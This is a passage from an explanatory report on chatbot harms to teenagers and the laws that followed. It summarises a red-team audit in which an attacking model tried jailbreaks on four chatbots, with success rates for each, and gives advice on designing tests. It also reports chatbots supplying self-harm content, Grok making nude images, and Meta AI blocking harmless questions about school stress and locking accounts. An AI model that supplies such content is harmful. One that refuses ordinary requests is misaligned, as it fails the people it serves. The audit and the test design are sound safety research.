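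Of 420 attacks, 145 succeeded. Steel and colleagues ran most of them on two versions of each product, the public app and the API that other businesses use to build on the model. The API usually has fewer safeguards. The table compares their results with those of the earlier study.

| Product | Gave help, CCDH | Attack succeeded in the app, Steel and colleagues | Attack succeeded through the API, Steel and colleagues |
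|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Over half | 67% | 62% |
| ChatGPT | 61% | 38% | 62% |
| Claude | 31% | About 7% | 2% |
| Meta AI | 97% | 5% | Not available |

ChatGPT's app resisted more attacks than its API did, so testing only the API would have underestimated the app's resistance. The difference may not be due to added safeguards, because the researchers used a free account, on which the app mostly ran a smaller model than the one they tested through the API. An app also adds a system prompt, classifiers, age restrictions and a memory of earlier chats, and the company can change any of these without announcing a new model. The app results are relevant to parents, and the API results to a business that builds a homework helper on the same model. The researchers reached the APIs through an intermediary, so results from a direct connection might differ slightly.

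Meta had said that it fixed the problem, but Meta AI's fall from 97% to 5% is weak evidence that it did. The two studies asked for different things in different ways. The 5% figure is also low because a classifier in Meta's app cut off 87% of the conversations, mostly at the harmless opening message, before the attack had got going.

### Keeping teenagers out, or in a safer version

In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat with its characters for under-18s, and it did so that November. This restriction doesn't depend on catching each bad reply. It fully solves the problem for teenagers who stay out, but it doesn't help those who claim to be adults unless the company detects their real age.

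None of the four products in the McGill audit verified ages at sign-up. OpenAI and Meta instead estimate who is under 18 from how people use their accounts. In October 2025, Meta promised to apply its protections to suspected teenagers even if they claim to be adults, and planned to let parents supervise AI chats from early 2026. Steel and colleagues found no published error rates for any of these systems, so outsiders can't tell how many children the systems miss.

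The best independent check so far is of ChatGPT. OpenAI announced parental controls in September 2025 and launched a mode for users aged 13 to 17 on 18 August 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says the company automatically places users in this mode if they give an age in that range or its system estimates that they are under 18. Parents who link their accounts can manage features such as voice and image generation, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*, and OpenAI may alert them in some high-risk situations.

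Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates technology for families, had already tested ChatGPT with teenage accounts that July and early August. After the launch it ran the same prompts again on the same kinds of accounts, more than 4,000 in all. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rates the chatbot an "unacceptable risk". ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role play, but it failed to refer users to crisis support in more than a quarter of the cases where it should have, and some protections had got worse since the launch.

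The parental controls also did badly. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, but none triggered an alert. Only accounts with weeks of such conversations did. Accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version, even when the tester claimed to be 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it.

OpenAI replied that the testing did not reflect how its safeguards for teenagers work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026). This objection is somewhat persuasive for age prediction, which uses signals such as when an account is active. An adult tester may not produce the same pattern as a child who logs on after school. The objection is less persuasive for the alerts, because a teenager can be in danger on the first day of using an account. Common Sense Media takes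 some money from the companies whose products it rates, but says these companies have no control over its findings.

Parents also get alerts only if they have linked their accounts. Common Sense Media says parental controls on social media don't help most families because people don't understand or adopt them. If one family in five linked accounts and the alerts caught half of all emergencies, parents would hear about one emergency in ten.

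### How a repair comes undone

Companies often fix the particular fault that got them into trouble and leave related ones unfixed. In November 2025 Common Sense Media reported that chatbot companies had worked on suicide prevention, but that their products still failed teenagers with other conditions, including eating disorders and psychosis. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) also found that chatbots gave good scripted answers to clear, short prompts but did much worse in long conversations. Similarly, according to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI's version for teenagers largely dropped the follow-up questions that keep people talking, but kept other phrases that encouraged them to stay, even in a crisis. Robbie Torney, who runs Common Sense Media's AI programmes, said the new version "isn't actually acting that differently" from the old one (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for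 Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*).

A repair can also disappear when the company changes the model. Google released a new version of Gemini's Flash model during the McGill audit, so Steel and colleagues ran their API tests on both. The overall success rate of the attacks rose only from 58% to 62%, but the results for particular harms changed much more. Attacks seeking self-harm content succeeded in 10 of 12 attempts on the old version and 4 of 12 on the new one. For attacks seeking messages that bully a child, success rose from 1 of 6 attempts to all 6. These samples are small, but a company that tested for only one of these harms would have misjudged the new version.

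Sometimes a repair covers only part of a product. xAI stopped its public @Grok account from undressing people in photos, but the app and website still did it. ChatGPT's protections for teenagers don't apply to accounts registered to adults, and a teenager needs only a false birthdate to open one.

Users can also switch to other AI tools. Jesse Van Rootselaar said she would do so after ChatGPT began steering her towards safety. A distressed teenager who gives up on a general chatbot may try an app marketed as therapy, but Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* found that such apps are often no safer. It rated Wysa, one of the most popular, an unacceptable risk.

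A repair can be worth making and still protect the public less than the company's own figures suggest, because some people refused by one app will try another. Suppose 100 determined people try to get harmful content from an app that provides it 38% of the time, and half of those it refuses then try a second app that provides it 67% of the time. About 59 of them succeed. If the first company repairs its app so that it provides the content only 5% of the time, its own failures fall by 87%. But more people now try the second app, so about 37 still succeed, which is 37% fewer than before the repair.

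### The price of blocking too much

Meta AI's classifier shows that a repair can also block harmless messages. In the McGill audit, Steel and colleagues found that the app often blocked opening messages on subjects such as school stress, nutrition and immigration policy, then locked the account for 24 hours. A teenager who asked about coping with school could get no help and lose access for a day. Ordinary users may meet fewer blocks, because the researchers reused accounts that had made harmful requests before, and Meta's system may have treated those accounts more strictly.

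Meta AI cut off 10 of 12 conversations in the self-harm tests, usually before it could offer a crisis line. Steel and colleagues count these cutoffs as the classifier working correctly. That's fair when the user is an attacker seeking harmful instructions, but a frightened 15-year-old might need the crisis line more than the block. Claude's app offered a crisis resource in 11 of 12 such conversations and still refused the harmful requests.

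Gentler measures also annoy people. In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a system that moved sensitive or emotional conversations to a different model in the middle of a chat. In a post that Willison (2025) reproduced, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, acknowledged "strong reactions" from users. The October update had the small side effect of giving more invented answers on a test of short factual questions, 52% of the time compared with 49% for August's version, according to OpenAI's addendum.

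Steel and colleagues did not count wrongful refusals in general. They argue that competition largely corrects excessive caution, since users leave a chatbot that refuses too much, while companies rarely lose a customer when a chatbot harms someone. This is a good reason to worry more about harmful answers. The argument applies less well to Meta AI, which is built into WhatsApp and Instagram and doesn't depend on people seeking it out.

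### Designing a better test

Testers should use the same prompts before and after the repair, as Common Sense Media did. They should keep some of those prompts secret, because a company can train its model to pass a list it has seen. They should also run the prompts in the public app from several kinds of account, including a teenager's account registered to an adult, and record which model answered.

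Many of the test conversations should be long, because a chatbot that handles one alarming sentence well may lose track when real users change subjects, make jokes, or mention a plan and come back to it two days later. Clinicians should grade a sample without knowing which replies came from the repaired version. They should read each reply in full, because a reply can include a hotline number and still be unsafe. In the McGill audit, chatbots offered a crisis resource in 49 of the self-harm conversations, and in three of these they also supplied the harmful content.

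Testers need to run each conversation many times. In 27% of the audit's test cases, some attacks with the same goal succeeded and others failed. The attacking model wrote new messages each time, so some of that variation came from differences in the messages. Still, a chatbot that fails one time in five will pass a single test 80% of the time, and three in a row about half the time. Testers would need 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it fail at least once.

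For every dangerous conversation, the test should include a harmless one that resembles it, such as a nurse asking about overdoses or a novelist writing a murder scene. Suppose a repair cuts harmful answers from 30% to 5%. Most people would call it a success if wrongful refusals rose from 2% to 3%, but a rise to 40% would mean the company had mostly taught its chatbot to refuse more requests.

The tester should repeat all this whenever the company changes the model, which can be every few weeks. This may not cost much, since Steel and colleagues spent only about $42 on outside AI services for their whole audit, not counting their own time. They ran the attacking model on a university computer and used the free versions of the apps.

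## How does a public scandal become a new law?

Companies made most of the repairs to their chatbots voluntarily, so they can usually undo them without permission. Legislators in the United States, Britain and the EU have tried to make some of these repairs legal duties. Two scandals put the most pressure on legislators: the Reuters report on Meta's rules, which had let chatbots flirt with children, and the large number of sexualised pictures that Grok made the following winter.

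### From a leaked document to SB 243

Reuters published its report on 14 August 2025. The next day Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, announced an investigation of Meta. By the end of the month, 44 state attorneys general from both parties had written to Meta, OpenAI, Character.AI and other developers to demand guardrails for children. Texas had also opened an investigation into whether Meta and Character.AI had misled people by marketing chatbots as mental health support, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by JCOTS, a technology commission of the Virginia legislature.

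On 16 September, Megan Garcia and Matthew Raine, Adam's father, told a Senate subcommittee chaired by Hawley about their sons' deaths. A third parent testified anonymously. On 13 October, 60 days after the Reuters report, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots.

Sixty days is very fast for a law, but SB 243 was older than the scandal. State senator Steve Padilla had introduced it in January 2025, and New York had already passed the first American chatbot law as part of its 2025 budget. The Meta report and the testimony probably made SB 243 harder to oppose, but Newsom still vetoed a stricter bill the same day he signed SB 243, saying the stricter one might end up banning minors from using chatbots altogether.

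SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires a company that runs a companion chatbot to have a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must tell the user that the chatbot isn't human, suggest a break every three hours, and take steps to prevent sexually explicit material. Someone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

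The law would have stopped only some of what Reuters found. It restricts sexually explicit material, and much of the romantic talk that Meta's standards allowed isn't explicit. Its protections for minors also apply only when the company knows the user is a minor, so a 13-year-old who registers as an adult may get none of them.

An earlier version of SB 243 was stronger. JCOTS reports that many advocacy groups withdrew their endorsement after legislators changed the bill at the industry's request, for example by exempting smart speakers and video games.

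### What other states copied

In 2026 legislators in 34 states proposed around 100 chatbot bills. Governors had signed 16 of them by the end of July. Ten of the bills that passed had special rules for minors. Several states, including Colorado, Georgia and Washington, modelled their proposals on SB 243, and most proposals contain much the same duties:

- telling users at regular intervals that the chatbot isn't human
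- detecting signs of suicide or self-harm and referring the user to a crisis service
- stopping chatbots from posing as licensed medical professionals
- limiting sexual content, unpredictable rewards and manipulative design for minors
- reporting on safety measures and harmful incidents, often once a year

The state's attorney general usually enforces these duties. Private lawsuits like those California allows are more contentious, because they let families act when officials don't, but also expose companies to many more claims.

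The first two duties are the easiest to comply with, but they may not be enough. Adam Raine died after conversations with ChatGPT, and Jonathan Gavalas died after conversations with Gemini. If OpenAI's and Google's accounts of those conversations are right, both chatbots were already doing roughly what these laws require.

JCOTS therefore recommends design rules that would require companies to offer a default chatbot that flatters people less, doesn't pretend to feel empathy and can't hold romantic conversations. The rules would also ban tricks that make a chat hard to leave. JCOTS admits there is little evidence yet on how much such features harm the population as a whole. It recommends that legislators review the data a year after passing a law, which is sensible because the rules are untested.

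Enforcement is another weakness. Many bills require "reasonable efforts" or what is "technically feasible", but states generally have no technical agency to define those terms, and their attorneys general have many other duties. The bills also often exempt customer service chatbots, so many would not cover a bot like Air Canada's.

In 2026, Virginia's legislators sent two bills for study instead of passing them. One would have required companies to tell the attorney general within 15 days about deaths, suicide attempts and severe injuries linked to a chatbot, and to try to notify emergency services within 24 hours if a user showed signs of a mental health crisis. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week. If three million Virginians used chatbots and that rate held for them, emergency services would get 4,500 reports a week. Reporting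 known injuries to the attorney general would be far more manageable and would give officials some of the evidence they lack.

### Congress and the White House

Congress had passed no chatbot law by August 2026. Hawley introduced the GUARD Act six weeks after the parents testified. It would ban minors from using AI companions and require companies to verify users' ages. The House of Representatives has passed a milder bill, the KIDS Act, which would require chatbots to disclose that they aren't human, give minors crisis resources and remind them to take a break after three hours. Any bill that hasn't become law when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

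A third proposal, the SAFE BOTs Act, would impose similar duties but stop states from passing laws on the same matters. National companies have reason to prefer one rule to 34, but a weak federal law could cancel stronger state ones.

Earlier attempts to override the states have mostly failed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that discouraged states from passing "onerous" AI laws. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and this one made an exception for child safety. JCOTS says that several states concentrated on minors because of that exception. The order may therefore have influenced whom the new laws protect, even though Gavalas was 36 and JCOTS found that chatbots' emotional harms also affect adults.

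### Britain: one quick law and one slow one

British law already banned sharing an intimate picture of someone without their consent, including a picture made by AI. Since 6 February 2026 it has also been an offence to create such a picture or ask for one without consent, as Ofcom noted in setting out the next steps in its investigation of X. Parliament had approved this offence in June 2025, but ministers hadn't brought it into force. Once people were publicly using Grok to undress women in pictures, that delay became very hard to defend. The offence took effect 40 days after X says it noticed the problem.

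In December 2025, shortly before the surge on X, the government also promised to outlaw nudification tools, which are programs designed to make fake nude pictures. In January it said it would do this through the Crime and Policing Bill. A ban on tools designed for this purpose is harder to apply to Grok, a general-purpose chatbot, than to an app that only makes such pictures.

The slower reform concerns chatbots that talk with one person at a time and don't search the web. The Online Safety Act leaves out many of these. Ministers knew about this gap before the scandal. The technology secretary discussed how to regulate chatbots with a parliamentary committee on 3 December 2025, more than three weeks before X noticed the pictures.

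The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave ministers a power to close the gap. On 8 December 2026 the government began consulting on how to use that power (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026)). The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and ministers plan to put regulations before Parliament later that year. Companies would have to assess the risk that their chatbots produce illegal content and take steps to reduce it. The proposals also cover image, video and audio generators, and AI agents. Ofcom could then investigate services such as the standalone Grok app and impose the same fines on them as it can on X.

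The proposals cover illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material and encouragement to suicide. They would do little about a chatbot that flatters a lonely person for months without saying anything unlawful. Regulations are quicker to make than another act, but Parliament normally has to accept or reject them whole, so a badly drafted definition would be hard to correct.

### The EU bans nudification systems

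When the Grok scandal broke, the EU already had a bill under way to which it could add a ban on nudification systems. In November 2025 the European Commission had proposed to simplify the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and to delay parts of it. Michael McNamara, the Irish member of the European Parliament responsible for the bill, led the push for the ban (Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push*). Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, EU governments agreed on 29 June, and the ban has applied since 2 December.

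The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans AI systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. A parallel clause covers child sexual abuse material.

A company breaks the ban if it puts an AI system on the market whose purpose is to make such material. It also breaks the ban if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system and the company lacks adequate safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse that people notice or report. The second rule is the relevant one for a general chatbot like Grok. It applies even if nobody shares the picture, so it also covers private apps.

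The regulation's preamble says that safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably" prevent such material or make it sufficiently unlikely. xAI would have had trouble meeting that standard in January 2026, when rival chatbots were refusing requests that Grok fulfilled.

But the EU's ban would not cover most of the pictures that caused the Grok scandal in January. The preamble limits intimate parts to the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts, and excludes partly nude pictures that don't reveal them. The ban therefore doesn't cover a colleague's photograph altered to show her in an ordinary bikini, unless the picture also shows sexual activity. The legislators wanted a narrow rule that would respect free expression and allow uses such as virtual fitting rooms. Their choice is defensible, and other laws may still apply to the picture.

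The ban also applies to people who use an AI system to make such material. However, the AI Act generally excludes purely personal use, so making a fake nude at home is mainly a matter for criminal law.

National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) points out that for small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts. A nudification site with a turnover of €2 million would therefore face a fine of at most €140,000, which its owners might treat as a business expense.

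Nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still available in the EU on the afternoon the ban took effect, according to a check by the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation for Green members of the European Parliament. The ten sites had received more than 38 million visits in October, including over six million from the EU (NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026)). Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green who has been a target of deepfakes, compared an unenforced ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras".

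One afternoon is too soon to judge the enforcement, but it does show that most of these sites' owners were not deterred by a ban that had been public for more than four months. The European Commission has gone after the routes people use to find the apps. In *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, it announced that it had asked Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing to stop the apps from spreading. Those companies have offices in Europe and a great deal to lose, so this may work better than chasing anonymous site owners. The Commission's guidelines on the ban are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027.

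### Which chatbots must report serious incidents?

The regulation that banned nudification systems also delayed a duty to report failures to the authorities. Article 73 of the AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving "high-risk" systems. These include deaths, serious harm to health, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights (Latham & Watkins). The duty was to start in August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025), but it will now start in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others (Latvijas Banka, *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*).

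Even then, it will cover few of the chatbots that people confide in. A system counts as high-risk if it is part of a regulated product or is intended for certain uses, such as choosing job applicants, marking students or controlling borders. A chatbot that screens CVs could qualify, but a companion chatbot generally doesn't, even if a user dies after talking to it.

Article 55 separately requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most powerful ones, to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. This should cover the models behind ChatGPT and its main rivals, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. The office sent developers its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

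The two duties leave a gap. Suppose a small company builds a companion app on a modest model, and the app encourages a teenager to kill herself. The app isn't high-risk and the model isn't powerful enough to count as a systemic risk, so neither article requires a report.

It's also unclear how serious an incident has to be before a company must report it, which leaves a company that would rather not report a good deal of room to argue. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* quotes a Commission spokesperson who confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a security incident known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that OpenAI did have to report its July incident involving Hugging Face, but that similar incidents in future may not have to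 be reported.

### Does scandal make good law?

The dates suggest that the quickest laws were already written when the scandals broke, not drafted in a panic as people often fear. The count for SB 243 starts with the Reuters report, and the counts for the others start on 28 December 2025, when X says it became aware of the pictures.

| Rule | Its state when the scandal broke | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
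| SB 243 | Before the legislature for over six months | 60 days to signature |
| UK offence of creating intimate images | Passed but not in force | 40 days to take effect |
| EU ban on nudification systems | Unwritten, but a suitable bill was under way | 339 days to apply |
| UK duties for one-to-one chatbots | Unwritten | 345 days to a consultation |

A scandal seems to be better at getting a drafted law passed than at getting a new one written. It also draws attention to one kind of harm. The EU banned nudification systems in the same regulation that postponed its reporting rules, and the delay got much less notice.

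Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new ban when it could have vigorously enforced existing rules such as the Digital Services Act. In Vergnolle's view, xAI removed its guardrails or never built them because it was pursuing speed, edginess and market value. If the Commission can't secure real consequences in a case involving child sexual abuse material, where the illegality is clearest, another law will probably not deter anyone.

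In Britain, the old rules clearly didn't reach private chatbots, which is the usual argument for a new law. Ofcom had to leave the standalone Grok app out of its investigation. The argument is less convincing in the EU, where data protection law covers private pictures and the Digital Services Act may cover every version of Grok. The new ban does add something, because the Digital Services Act's strictest duties apply only to very large services, and smaller nudification sites can also do a lot of damage. But it gives officials another law to enforce when they still haven't finished their case against X after 11 months.

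The main legal objection to the American state laws is free speech, which is also Character.AI's main defence against Megan Garcia. JCOTS thinks it is too early to tell whether anyone will challenge the laws on that ground. A law that requires a break reminder should be easier to defend than one that forbids a subject, which is one reason to regulate design. But design and speech are hard to separate when the design consists of how a chatbot talks.

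Rules for minors also create a privacy problem, because a company has to find out which users are minors. Checking may mean collecting identity documents or selfies from adults as well as children. Character.AI's bankruptcy shows that a company may later have to sell its users' data. A law could reduce the risk by requiring companies to delete the proof of age once they have checked it.

Costs are hardest on small companies. The Virginia bill on emergency reports set penalties of up to $50,000 per violation and counted each day as a separate violation, so a month-long breach could cost $1.5 million. A large company could easily pay that, but a start-up might have to close. The EU cited higher-than-expected compliance costs as one reason for changing the AI Act, including its timetable.

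Polls suggest that the American public wanted action. In an Ipsos survey cited by JCOTS, 60% of Americans favoured government regulation to ensure that what AI produces doesn't cause harm. That is easy to agree with, since the question as reported mentions no drawbacks. The result doesn't measure how many people would upload a passport to talk to a chatbot, or would want a company to call an ambulance because of a message.

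Teenagers, whom many of these laws are meant to protect, are divided about AI's effect on society. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 64% of them said they used chatbots. When asked about the effect on society, 31% expected it to be positive, 26% negative and 34% an equal mixture. Congress heard from bereaved parents. JCOTS recommends that Virginia's legislators also ask young people for their views before trying again to legislate.
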